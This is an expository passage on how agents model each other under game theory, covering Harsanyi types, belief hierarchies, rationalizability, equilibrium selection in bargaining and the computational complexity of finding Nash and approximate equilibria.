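In the contribution game, every type has the same beliefs about costs. With the two firms, however, a firm's own costs affect what it believes about its rival, and the rival knows this.

A low-cost firm 1 gives probability 0.8 to firm 2 having low costs. A low-cost firm 2 would give probability 0.8 to firm 1 having low costs, and a high-cost firm 2 would give 0.2. Firm 1's second-order expectation is therefore an 80 per cent chance that firm 2's probability is 0.8 and a 20 per cent chance that it is 0.2, which averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. At the next level, firm 1 estimates firm 2's guess at the probability firm 1 gives to firm 2 having low costs. A low-cost firm 2 would guess 0.68 on average and a high-cost firm 2 would guess 0.32, so firm 1 expects 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608 on average. The four numbers in the table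 of R∗ are enough to continue the calculation to any level.

In Manea's general method, a type's first-order belief is the probability it gives to each possibility for the facts that determine utilities, summed over all the types the other player might be. Its second-order belief comes from grouping the other player's types by their first-order beliefs and adding up the probabilities in each group. Repeating this step produces each higher level from the one below. The levels are consistent with each other because they all come from the same distribution.

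Harsanyi had shown how types generate beliefs about beliefs, but not whether a type could represent every reasonable hierarchy of beliefs. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that it could. Their construction starts with every possible hierarchy and removes the incoherent ones. For instance, a firm's first-order belief can't give probability 0.8 to its rival having low costs if its second-order belief, which covers the rival's costs and beliefs together, implies 0.6. The firm must also be certain that its rival's beliefs are coherent, certain that the rival is certain the firm's beliefs are coherent, and so on. The remaining hierarchies make up the *universal type space*.

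In this space, specifying a type is equivalent to specifying a probability distribution over the unknown facts and the other players' types. *Data as Commodity* (2025) points out that this is circular, since the definition of a type refers to types. The circularity is not a problem here because Mertens and Zamir first built the space from the hierarchies and then proved that it has this property. Manea presents a later version of the result, which Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel published in 1993.

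The universal type space contains every coherent hierarchy of beliefs, so Harsanyi's use of types doesn't exclude any. It also contains hierarchies that no shared prior could have generated, so it doesn't show that a shared prior exists. *Data as Commodity* calls it the correct general answer but "useless for computation", because the second level already consists of probability distributions over a continuum and each further level is built on the one before. A practical utility model therefore starts from a short list of types, and whoever writes the list decides which beliefs the agents can have.

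The way types are correlated can matter even when it leaves every belief in the hierarchy unchanged. In an example adapted from Manea, player 2 calls heads or tails on a hidden coin and gets nothing either way. Player 1 can take a safe 0.6 or bet that the call will match the coin, which pays 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If neither player has any information, the call matches half the time, so player 1 takes the 0.6.

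Now each player receives a private signal, A or B. Neither signal alone is informative about the coin, but when the two signals are the same, the coin is heads with probability 2/3, and when they differ, it is tails with probability 2/3. Both players still think heads has a probability of one half, and each is certain that the other thinks so, at every level. Player 2 can call heads after A and tails after B, which is a best response because player 2 gets nothing from any call. If player 2 does this and player 1 has seen A, the call matches the coin with probability 2/3, so betting is better than taking the safe 0.6. The two situations therefore have the same hierarchies of beliefs about the coin but different Bayesian equilibria. Predicting player 1 requires knowing how the two signals together relate to the coin, which the shared prior specifies and the hierarchies leave out.

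### What the agents must have in common

Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Everything in the construction except the private types is supposed to be common knowledge. Battigalli describes this as an informal assumption that the players commonly know the game as written, or at least that this description of the game is true and they commonly believe it.

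In the contribution game, it must be common knowledge what the project is worth, that each agent knows its own cost, and that costs are independent and uniform on 0 to 2. The agents' rationality must also be common knowledge, at least if they are to reach 2/3 by narrowing the threshold's possible range from both sides. In games where that reasoning leaves several possibilities open, the agents must also expect the same equilibrium.

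Harsanyi's method spares the agents from calculating an infinite series of expectations, but it assumes that the prior is common knowledge, which is also an infinite series. Both agents know the prior, both know that both know it, and so on. If an agent is unsure whether the other has the same prior, a modeller can include that uncertainty in the types, but the agents then need common knowledge of a prior over the expanded types.

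What the players know about each other's information can change the prediction. In an example from the University of Helsinki lecture, player 1 chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 if player 2 is cautious and 0 otherwise. Player 2 can be cautious or bet on which of two equally likely states is true. Against the risky action, caution gives player 2 a payoff of 2, a correct bet 3 and a wrong bet 0. Against the safe action, the payoffs are a small fraction of these, for instance 0.2, 0.3 and 0. If player 2 doesn't know the state, player 2 is cautious, so player 1 takes the risk and both get 2. If player 2 learns the state and player 1 knows this, player 2 will bet correctly, so player 1 plays safe and gets 1, while player 2 gets only 0.3. If player 2 learns the state secretly, player 1 still takes the risk and player 2 gets 3.

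Knowing something to many levels may have very different effects from common knowledge. Manea illustrates this with Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game. Two players each choose whether to join a venture. In the good state, joining together gives each 0.4, joining alone gives −0.6, and staying out gives 0. In the bad state, joining is always worse than staying out. The states are equally likely, and only player 1 learns which is true. If the state is good, player 1's computer automatically sends a message, player 2's computer confirms it, player 1's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a one in two chance of getting lost.

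In the good state, joining is worthwhile only if the other player joins with a probability of at least 0.6. If the good state were common knowledge, both could join, since each would be making a best response to the other. With the messages, neither ever does:

1. In the bad state, player 1 stays out.
2. If player 2 has received nothing, the state was bad (probability 1/2) or it was good and the first message got lost (probability 1/4). The bad state therefore has a probability of 2/3, so player 1 joins with a probability of at most 1/3, and player 2 stays out.
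3. If player 1 has sent a message and heard nothing back, either that message got lost (1/4) or the reply did (1/8). There is a 2/3 chance that player 2 received nothing and is staying out, so player 1 stays out as well.

The same argument applies after every further message. Even after a hundred messages have arrived, each player thinks its own last message is more likely to have been lost than the reply, and stays out.

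Manea then changes only the payoffs in the state where no messages go out, so that joining there is always better than staying out. Player 1 now joins in that state, and the same chain of 2/3 probabilities leads every type of both players to join. Once a few messages have arrived, both players know they are not in that state, and the payoffs in the state they are in have not changed.

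## Do utility functions and rationality settle what an agent will do?

In the contribution game with costs between 0 and 2, the agents can work out the threshold of 2/3 from the shared prior and each other's rationality. In many other games, this kind of information doesn't settle what the agents will do. Hazelflax complained that game theory doesn't always determine which strategy is best, and economists have worked out fairly precisely when this complaint is justified.

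### Choices that survive repeated removal

Suppose players know each other's utility functions, and it is common knowledge that everyone is rational. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked what follows from this alone. Their answer was the *rationalizable* strategies. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other players, and that belief gives probability only to strategies the others could justify in the same way. With two players, we can find these strategies by repeated removal:

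1. Remove every strategy that isn't a best response to any belief about the other player.
2. Repeat this with the strategies that remain, allowing only beliefs about those.
3. Stop when a round removes nothing.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first round removes cooperation, leaving only defection. In the stag hunt, it removes nothing, because stag is the best response to stag and hare is the best response to hare.

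Each round uses one more level of knowledge. Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, proved that a rational player who knows that the others are rational will choose a strategy that survives two rounds. If the player also knows that the others know everyone is rational, the choice survives three rounds, and so on. They also proved that any strategy that survives every round is compatible with common knowledge of rationality, so no argument from rationality alone could eliminate more strategies.

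The survivors can include much more than the Nash equilibria. This is a smaller version of a game from Bernheim's paper, with the row player's utility first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **Middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

The only Nash equilibrium is Middle and Centre, which gives each player 3. But the row player can also justify Top. Top is best if the column player chooses Right, which is best for a column player who expects Bottom. Bottom is best for a row player who expects Left, which is best for a column player who expects Top. This brings the chain back to Top, so it can repeat forever. The row player has to believe that the column player is wrong about her, but not that anyone is irrational. Bernheim adds that if both players stick to the corners of the payoff table and outguess each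 other equally often, they average 3.5, more than they get in equilibrium.

### The contribution game with costs from 0 to 1

In the contribution game, a small change in the shared prior determines how much removal achieves. If costs are uniform on 0 to *m*, the best response to a threshold of *t* is 1 − *t*/*m*.

If *m* is 2, changing the other agent's threshold by 0.1 changes the best response by only 0.05, so removal leaves only the threshold 2/3. Bernheim proved more generally that only one strategy for each player survives in a two-player game where best responses always lie closer together than the strategies they respond to.

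If *m* is 1, the best response is 1 − *t*, and a change of 0.1 remains a change of 0.1. Any threshold *t* between 0 and 1 is a best response to 1 − *t*, which is itself a best response to *t*, so every threshold survives. Every pair of thresholds that adds up to 1 is also an equilibrium. Here are three of them:

| Thresholds of agents 1 and 2 | Chance that the project goes ahead | Expected utility of agent 1 | Expected utility of agent 2 |
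| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each agent prefers the equilibria in which the other pays more often. The equilibrium that treats them equally has the lowest combined utility of any equilibrium, even though it looks like a natural compromise. If each agent holds out for its own favorite equilibrium, both use a threshold of 0, so neither pays and both get nothing.

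The nested reasoning that alternates between 1 and 0 doesn't help either. Two agents who both stop at 1 will both pay every time, which wastes one payment, and two who both stop at 0 will never pay. They reach an equilibrium only if one happens to stop at 1 and the other at 0.

These two cases are clearly distinct in theory but less so in practice. With costs uniform on 0 to 1.1, only one threshold survives, at about 0.52. But once the agents have ruled out paying more than the project is worth, they need 49 further rounds to narrow the range to a width of 0.01, compared with 7 rounds when costs go up to 2. Bernheim doubted that real agents check enough levels for such results to be reliable.

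### Adding a third firm

The number of players can matter as much as the prior. Suppose firms choose how much to produce, production is free, and the price is 1 minus total output. If the other firms produce *Q* in total, a firm's best response is to produce (1 − *Q*)/2.

With two firms, neither will produce more than 1/2, the output of a monopolist. Each should therefore produce at least 1/4, and further rounds of this reasoning leave only 1/3. With three firms, one firm's best output is 0 if the other two produce 1/2 each, and 1/2 if they produce nothing. The same reasoning therefore rules out no output from 0 to 1/2, even though the only Nash equilibrium has each firm producing 1/4. Bernheim concedes that the extreme outputs require extreme and perhaps improbable expectations.

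He concluded that prediction faces a severe problem when many strategies survive. But he also showed that only one survives in some families of games, and that small changes to the best responses don't alter this. A utility model works well in these games without any assumption about which equilibrium the players expect.

### Bets and private information

When players share a prior, equilibrium can rule out behaviour that rationality alone permits. *Rationalizable Trade* (Morris and Skiadas, 2000) gives the example of two players who each look at their own playing card and then decide whether to stake $10. If both do, player 1 takes the pot when the cards' colours match, and player 2 takes it otherwise.

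Since one player's gain is the other's loss, two players with a shared prior can't both expect to gain on average. If they refuse bets with no expected gain, nobody bets in equilibrium. Yet betting survives removal:

- Player 1 should bet on a black card if player 2 bets only on black.
- Player 2 should bet on a black card if player 1 bets only on red.
- Player 1 should bet on a red card if player 2 bets only on red.
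- Player 2 should bet on a red card if player 1 bets only on black.

These four plans support each other in a loop. Morris and Skiadas proved that whether such a bet survives depends only on which combinations of private information the players consider possible and who would gain in each. The likelihood of each combination and the size of the stakes make no difference.

Removal is enough in a similar game with envelopes. Each player opens an envelope containing up to $10 and can offer to swap. A player with $10 won't offer. A player with $9 could gain only from someone with $10, who won't offer, so the player with $9 won't offer either. The same reasoning applies to each smaller amount in turn.

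### When expectations form a Nash equilibrium

Rationality alone doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives conditions that would, using the players' *conjectures*, which are the probabilities they give to each other's actions.

If each of two players knows both utility functions, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. None of this has to be common knowledge. Suppose player 2 gives some probability to an action of player 1. Player 2 knows player 1's utility function and conjecture, and knows that player 1 is rational, so the action must be a best response to player 1's conjecture. The same argument works with the players swapped.

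In the stag hunt, suppose the first hunter assigns a probability of 0.8 to the second hunting stag. The second hunter knows this, and knows that 0.8 is above the critical value of two thirds, so it is certain that the first will hunt stag and will hunt stag too. The first hunter knows the second's conjecture and can work this out, so it should have assigned a probability of 1. Only three pairs of conjectures are consistent with this reasoning: both hunters are certain that the other will hunt stag, both are certain that the other will hunt hare, or both assign a probability of exactly two thirds to the other hunting stag.

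With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger need stronger conditions. The players must share a prior, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. Each player must still know all the utility functions and know that everyone is rational.

One of their examples shows why the shared prior matters. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A third player can take a safe 2 or a bet that pays 3 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. In the Nash equilibrium, the first two players choose independently with equal probabilities, so the bet is worth 1.5 and the third player takes the 2. But if the third player thinks the choices will match with probability 3/4, while the first two consider their choices independent, the third player values the bet at 2.25 and takes it. All three still agree that each choice on its own is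 equally likely to be heads or tails. Everyone's rationality and conjectures can be common knowledge, yet the players are not in a Nash equilibrium.

These theorems assume the players already know each other's expectations, but those expectations are much of what a utility model is supposed to work out. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest one way players could know them, which is that a car buyer may know the statistics a salesman uses to predict customers, but they say they don't want to make too much of the story. The later survey *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* concludes that such results don't satisfactorily justify Nash equilibrium, partly because of doubts about the shared prior.

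### Dividing ten dollars

Bargaining makes the gap especially clear. *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent as a program inside a deterministic world that is itself a program. Commenters tried to extend the idea to games and discussed a case in which two programs see each other's source code and each names a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each program gets what it named. Otherwise both get nothing.

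If neither program could see the other's code, all eleven ways of dividing the $10 exactly would be equilibria. Knowing that both programs want more money doesn't help us choose among these equilibria.

Suppose one program can read the other's code and always makes the best response to it. It might name 5 against a copy of itself, since the situation is symmetrical, but it names 1 against a program that always names 9. Anyone who expects to face it will send the program that always names 9, which gets $9 instead of $5, so a program that best-responds to everything is not a best response to itself.

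The fixed program has the advantage of a player who moves first. Rationality is more informative when players move in turn and see every earlier move. Bernheim showed that only one strategy per player survives in such games if no player is ever indifferent between two final outcomes and everyone expects best responses at every later point, even after a surprising move. Pearce found that the information in such games often rules out unreasonable Nash equilibria, such as those that depend on an empty threat. But when two people send programs at the same time, both can try to take the first mover's advantage, and if both programs name 9, both people get nothing.

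Whether the responding program could do better by refusing the $1 depends on why the sender asked for 9. Suppose that with probability *r*, the sender predicted how the program would respond and would have asked for only 5 from a program that refuses to give in. Otherwise, the sender would have asked for 9 regardless. Giving in earns $1 either way, while insisting on 5 earns $5 with probability *r* and nothing otherwise, so refusing is better if *r* is above one fifth. Neither the other program's code nor the sender's desire for money reveals *r*.

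One participant in the discussion argued that fairness and enforcement are separate problems. Enforcement means ensuring that nobody gains by departing from an agreed outcome, and programs that read each other's code can do this in several ways. But a method that enforces a 5–5 split could enforce 6–4 or 9–1 just as well, so it doesn't determine which split to enforce.

The same participant doubted that any program could maximise its own utility well in every game. If one could, letting it play against itself would produce a standard fair outcome for every game, and the literature on bargaining suggests that no such standard exists. The argument isn't a proof, but it explains why success in the Prisoner's Dilemma is weak evidence about bargaining. Identical players in a Prisoner's Dilemma have only one symmetrical outcome worth aiming for, but players whose positions differ can't rely on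 symmetry to choose an outcome.

Another suggestion was that such games leave out facts that settle real negotiations. In Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model, two players take turns making offers, and both lose from delay. If waiting one round reduces the value of money by 10 per cent for both, the player who makes the first offer gets $5.26 out of $10. If the reduction is 20 per cent for the second player and still 10 per cent for the first, the first gets $7.14. A player's patience is part of its utility function, so a more complete utility function does help predict the outcome here. But the prediction also relies on the rule that the players alternate offers.

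### Rules for choosing an equilibrium

Theorists have proposed several ways to pick one equilibrium from many. Bernheim objects that even a method that always succeeded would be "a psychological hypothesis rather than a characterization of rationality". It would predict behaviour only if the players already saw the equilibrium it picks as the obvious one. A modeller can add such a rule to a utility model, but it has to be the rule the other agent uses, and the modeller can't work out which rule that is from the agent's utility function.

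Thomas Schelling's *focal points* are choices that stand out to everyone involved. In his example, two people have to meet in New York without having arranged a place. According to Bernheim, two locals usually go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists usually go to the Empire State Building. If a local has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, neither place stands out. All of these people share the goal of meeting, so the difference between the cases comes entirely from what they know about each other's background.

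In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten published a general theory that selects one equilibrium in every game. Two of its criteria conflict in the stag hunt. *Payoff dominance* favours stag, because both hunters prefer that equilibrium. *Risk dominance* favours hare, because a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose stag or hare expects 1.5 from stag and 2 from hare. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi later proposed a theory that relied on risk dominance instead.

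Payoff dominance is less convincing in large groups. Suppose each of 101 investors gains $1 if everyone leaves their money in a fund, but those who stay lose $10 if anyone withdraws. Withdrawing costs nothing. Everyone prefers the equilibrium in which all of them stay, but staying is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others stay is above 10/11, about 0.909. An investor who gives each of the other 100 an independent 99.9 per cent chance of staying puts the chance that they all stay at only about 0.905, and so withdraws.

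John Nash proposed that bargainers choose the division that maximises the product of their gains in utility compared with no agreement. If both players value money in proportion to its amount, each gets $5 of the $10. If the second player's utility is instead the square root of the amount, the first gets $6.67 and the second $3.33. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant interpreted this division as what a new agent made up of both players would choose if its utility were the sum of the logarithms of their gains. Maximising that sum gives the same division, but neither player has that utility function.

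Nash derived his rule from several conditions, one of which is that removing options the players wouldn't have chosen should not change the result. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced that condition and got a different rule, which gives each player the same fraction of the most utility that player could have obtained. With the same two utility functions, their rule gives the first player $6.18 and the second $3.82. If the players can name fractions of a dollar, and the first follows Nash's rule while the second follows Kalai and Smorodinsky's, they ask for $6.67 and $3.82. These add up to $10.49, so both get nothing, although each knows the other's utility function exactly.

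## How much computation does a utility model save?

Even when a game has a single equilibrium, or the players share a rule for choosing among several, an agent with a utility model still has to find the equilibrium. In the contribution game, that means solving one equation, but for some other games no known method is fast enough to be usable. A utility model lets an agent avoid the simulation regress, but it saves computation only in some games and against some opponents.

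### Predicting a program from its code

Rice's theorem extends Turing's halting result to other questions about what programs do. It implies, for example, that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever cooperates. The blog post *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) notes that people nevertheless knew how most well-designed programs worked. With neural networks, they can mostly only look at the inputs and outputs.

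Predicting a program can take a lot of computation even if the program always halts. For example, a program might cooperate if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1. Its code is short and easy to understand, but computing that digit is probably infeasible. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) use such digits as an example in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, and know of no way to guess the *n*th digit better than chance in fewer than about *n* steps.

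If the only way to predict an opponent's program is to run it, the prediction takes as much computation as the opponent's own decision, which may be very little. A program that always defects takes a single step, and the growl-counting program in the tiger game needs only a subtraction, which is less computation than the utility model of the same player requires.

With a utility model, the modeller can use any method that gives the right answer. In the contribution game, the modeller can solve the equation for the threshold just as quickly even if the other agent's program finds it through a million rounds of nested reasoning.

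### Finding an equilibrium

Once an agent has predicted the probability of each of the other player's actions, it can easily calculate its best response. In a two-player game with 1,000 actions each, it multiplies each of the million utilities in its payoff table by the probability of the other player's action, then adds up the results for each of its own actions. Checking whether a proposed pair of strategies is an equilibrium takes about twice as much work, but finding an equilibrium is difficult.

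In a two-player *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, an equilibrium can be found by linear programming, which maximises a quantity subject to linear constraints. This takes *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Suppose two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 2 if both show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and loses 1 if they differ. If the first player shows heads with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* − 1 against heads and 1 − 2*p* against tails. Linear programming finds the *p* that makes the smaller of these as large as possible, which is 2/5. The first player then expects 1/5 whatever the second does, so it doesn't need to predict the second player's choice. The players also don't need to agree on an equilibrium, because every equilibrium of such a game gives a player the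 same utility, and combining strategies from different equilibria gives another equilibrium.

For other two-player games, the problem is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but no known method always finds one quickly. Its defining problem uses an enormous network in which each point has at most one way in and one way out, and two small circuits compute a point's neighbours. Given the start of a path, the task is to find another endpoint, of that path or any other. Following the path will reach one, but if each point has a 60-bit label, the path could have about 2⁶⁰ steps, which would take about 36 years at a billion steps per second. A PPAD-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others.

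*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts that Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved this for four players, and that Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved it for two. The proof turns the circuits of a path problem into a game in which every equilibrium carries out the circuits' calculations. A fast method for solving all two-player games would therefore also find the ends of such paths quickly.

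Small random changes to the payoffs don't generally make games easier to solve, so the difficulty isn't limited to contrived games. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) showed in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that no algorithm can solve the changed games in polynomial time on average unless every problem in PPAD has a fast randomised solution. Games that are close to zero-sum can also be hard. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that finding a sufficiently accurate approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when two teams of two players have exactly opposed interests.

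All of these results concern the worst case. The Prisoner's Dilemma takes two comparisons to solve, and plenty of larger games are also easy.

### Approximate equilibria

An agent could settle for an *ε-approximate* equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy when payoffs run from 0 to 1. For two players, the best polynomial-time method guarantees an ε of about 0.31, according to Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*.

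This guarantee is too loose to be much use for prediction. If we divide the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma by 3 so that they run from 0 to 1, a player always gets one third less by cooperating than by defecting. A player who cooperates 90 per cent of the time could therefore gain 0.3 by always defecting, so two such players are in a 0.31-approximate equilibrium, even though both players always defect in the only exact equilibrium.

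For a smaller fixed ε, the best known methods take *quasipolynomial* time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the number of actions *N* but more slowly than an exponential. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) gives the exponent of *N* as roughly (log *N*)/ε². If we ignore ε and use base-2 logarithms, a game with 1,000 actions would need about 10³⁰ steps. The same paper shows that no method can do much better if two conjectures hold. According to Deng and colleagues, OpenAI has proved a version of one of them. The other, PPAD-ETH, is that the path problem takes exponential time in the worst case.

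PPAD-ETH is named after the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted in October 2026. That hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of short conditions. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in *n*. Deng and colleagues explain that the savings are too small to contradict PPAD-ETH directly. The savings also make no practical difference. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, too many for any computer to store.

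### More players and more types

With many players, even writing down the game becomes impractical. If 30 players each have two actions, there are 2³⁰ combinations of actions and 30 utilities for each, or about 32 billion numbers. Approximation also gets harder with more players. An ε of 1 would allow any strategies, but Deng and colleagues proved that if PPAD-ETH holds, then for every ε below 1 there is some fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time method always works.

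The table shrinks if each player cares only about how many others choose each action. Each of the 30 players then needs only 60 numbers, one for each of its own two actions combined with each possible count from 0 to 29. Games like this are called anonymous games. Liu (2026), in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, gives the example of commuters who care about how crowded a road is. For a fixed number of actions and any fixed ε, polynomial-time methods find an ε-approximate equilibrium. But Liu showed that if ε has to shrink to 1/*n* as the number of players *n* grows, no polynomial-time method exists under PPAD-ETH, even with only three actions.

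Private information adds another exponential increase, because a strategy has to specify an action for every type. A player with ten types and five actions has 5¹⁰ strategies, or nearly ten million. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a game has a *pure* Bayesian equilibrium, in which no type randomises. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, for which nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group. As of December 2026, nobody knew whether fast methods exist for NP-complete problems, though existing tools often solve practical cases.

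Pure equilibria matter for prediction because they assign a definite action to every type. However, an agent might search for a very long time for one that doesn't exist. If it allows randomised strategies, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game, but finding one is at least as hard as in a game without private information. For first-price auctions with private values, where the winner pays their own bid, *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) reports that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete in one standard model. Finding an exact one is complete for FIXP, a class that includes finding exact equilibria in games with three or more players, where the probabilities can be irrational.

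Players with a mediator might avoid some of the difficulty. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by disobeying. Linear programming can find one from an ordinary payoff table. For games with several moves, *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) showed that the corresponding problem belongs to PPAD, so it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. Agents without a mediator or shared signal can't use these solutions.

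### Stopping at a finite depth

If a modeller can't find an equilibrium, the agent it is modelling probably can't either, so the equilibrium may be a poor prediction as well as hard to compute. Assuming that the other agent reasons through only a few levels takes less computation.

In a *level-k* model, a level-0 player follows some simple rule, a level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best response to level 1, and so on. In *cognitive hierarchy* models, players at each level instead expect a mixture of all the lower levels. Albrecht and Stone describe a version by Colin Camerer and colleagues in which the levels follow a Poisson distribution, so a single number, the average level, determines how common each level is.

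Take the earlier game in which two firms choose their output and the best response to a rival's output of *q* is (1 − *q*)/2. Suppose a level-0 firm ignores its rival and produces the monopoly output of 1/2, and the average level is 1.5:

| Level | Output in the level-k model | Output in the cognitive hierarchy model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.325 |
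| 3 | 0.313 | 0.329 |

With this average, level-1 firms are 1.5 times as common as level-0 firms. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a level-2 firm therefore expects its rival to produce 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.35, and produces 0.325 itself. Both models come close to the equilibrium output of 1/3 here, and their calculations always finish. In the game with 1,000 actions, a level-3 prediction takes three best responses, or about three million multiplications.

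The drawback is that every player has to think it reasons more deeply than the others. Two level-3 firms in the level-k model each wrongly expect the other to produce 0.375. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge the same weakness in their finite models, which can fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

The amount of computation rises quickly when an agent is also unsure which model is right. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's finitely nested interactive POMDPs, the planner may consider five models of the other agent, each of which may contain five models of the planner, and so on. Four levels give 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 chains of models, and five levels give 3,125. The planner has to solve a planning problem for each chain.

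These planning problems are PSPACE-hard when agents plan a fixed number of steps ahead, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Without a limit on how far ahead agents plan, the problems are undecidable, so no algorithm can solve all of them. Cutting off the nesting of beliefs therefore doesn't guarantee that a utility model can be computed.

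If all five models at one level contain the same five models at the next, the planner can solve each model once and reuse the solution, which leaves 20 planning problems instead of 625. A shared list of types makes this saving possible. But as the agents observe different things, their beliefs diverge, and the planner can no longer use the same solution for all of them.

*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) saves more computation by assuming that the other agent plans as if it could see the whole situation. The computation needed to predict that agent then grows only in proportion to the depth of reasoning and the number of steps. The approximation works well when the other agent's senses and control of its actions are precise, and less well when it has to act on poor information.

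*Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information* (Kets, 2014) limits the depth of beliefs without giving up equilibrium. Unlike Harsanyi's types, which have beliefs at every level, a type in Kets's model may assign probabilities to only some events. In one example, two of Bob's types believe the state of the world is "high". One thinks Ann believes this too, and the other thinks she believes it is "low". Ann's types can't tell these two apart, so she can assign a probability to Bob believing "high", but not to Bob believing that she believes it. Her reasoning therefore has a depth of two.

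This limit changes which equilibria are possible. Ann couldn't calculate her expected utility if Bob's two types acted differently, because she has no separate probability for each. Kets proved that ordinary Harsanyi types can reproduce every equilibrium of players with finite depth, but that for any choice of Harsanyi types, there is some game in which they also produce equilibria those players don't have. A modeller who uses the standard method for players with finite depth may therefore predict behaviour that depends on thoughts they never have. The modeller also still has to solve a game, because Kets keeps the equilibrium condition, whereas a level-k model only requires calculating a few best responses.

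### The cost of the prior

Writing the prior offsets some of the work that a utility model saves. With five agents and ten possible types for each, the prior needs a probability for each of 100,000 combinations. If the types are independent, 45 numbers are enough, but then an agent can't infer anything about the others' types from its own. Albrecht and Stone consider Harsanyi's setting "rather impractical" for designing an agent that will meet unknown agents, because someone has to make the distribution common knowledge.

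A universal prior covers all programs and gives more weight to shorter ones, so a designer who used one wouldn't have to choose a list of types. Ray Solomonoff proposed the standard version in the 1960s. No program can compute it exactly, because the probability of a prediction depends on which programs ever produce it, and determining that would require solving the halting problem. A prior over programs would also reintroduce code models and the computation needed to run them.

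Oesterheld and colleagues found a similar limit for an agent that learns from a long series of decisions. Each of its hypotheses recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to keep testing any hypothesis that promises more than the agent expects, and may reject it only if the results fall short of the promises. If the agent could be computed within the same time limit as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never follow this recommendation, so it would never get the evidence it needs to reject the hypothesis. The agent must therefore use more computing time than its hypotheses do, and an agent that considers every computable hypothesis can't itself be computable.

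### Agents with limited computing power

Ordinary Bayesian theory is little help to someone offered a bet on a remote digit of π, since its only recommendation is to calculate the digit. Oesterheld and colleagues designed their theory for agents that can't do that. They show that such agents can exist by describing an auction among hypotheses. The highest bidder makes the agent's choice, pays its bid and keeps the reward, so hypotheses that overestimate their rewards run out of money. Small regular allowances let them bid again later. The computing time the auction adds to that of the hypotheses can grow as slowly as the designer likes. If the digits are unpredictable to the agent, it learns to bet on a digit being 1 when the alternative is worth less than one half, and to decline when it is worth more.

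When two such agents play a game repeatedly, their behaviour can settle close to any pattern that gives each player more on average than it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs, a player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, so the agents could learn to cooperate and get 2 each, or take turns exploiting each other and average 1.5. This can happen even though they care only about the current round. The theory describes agents that could be built, but knowing their utility functions narrows down their behaviour even less than it does for ideal players.

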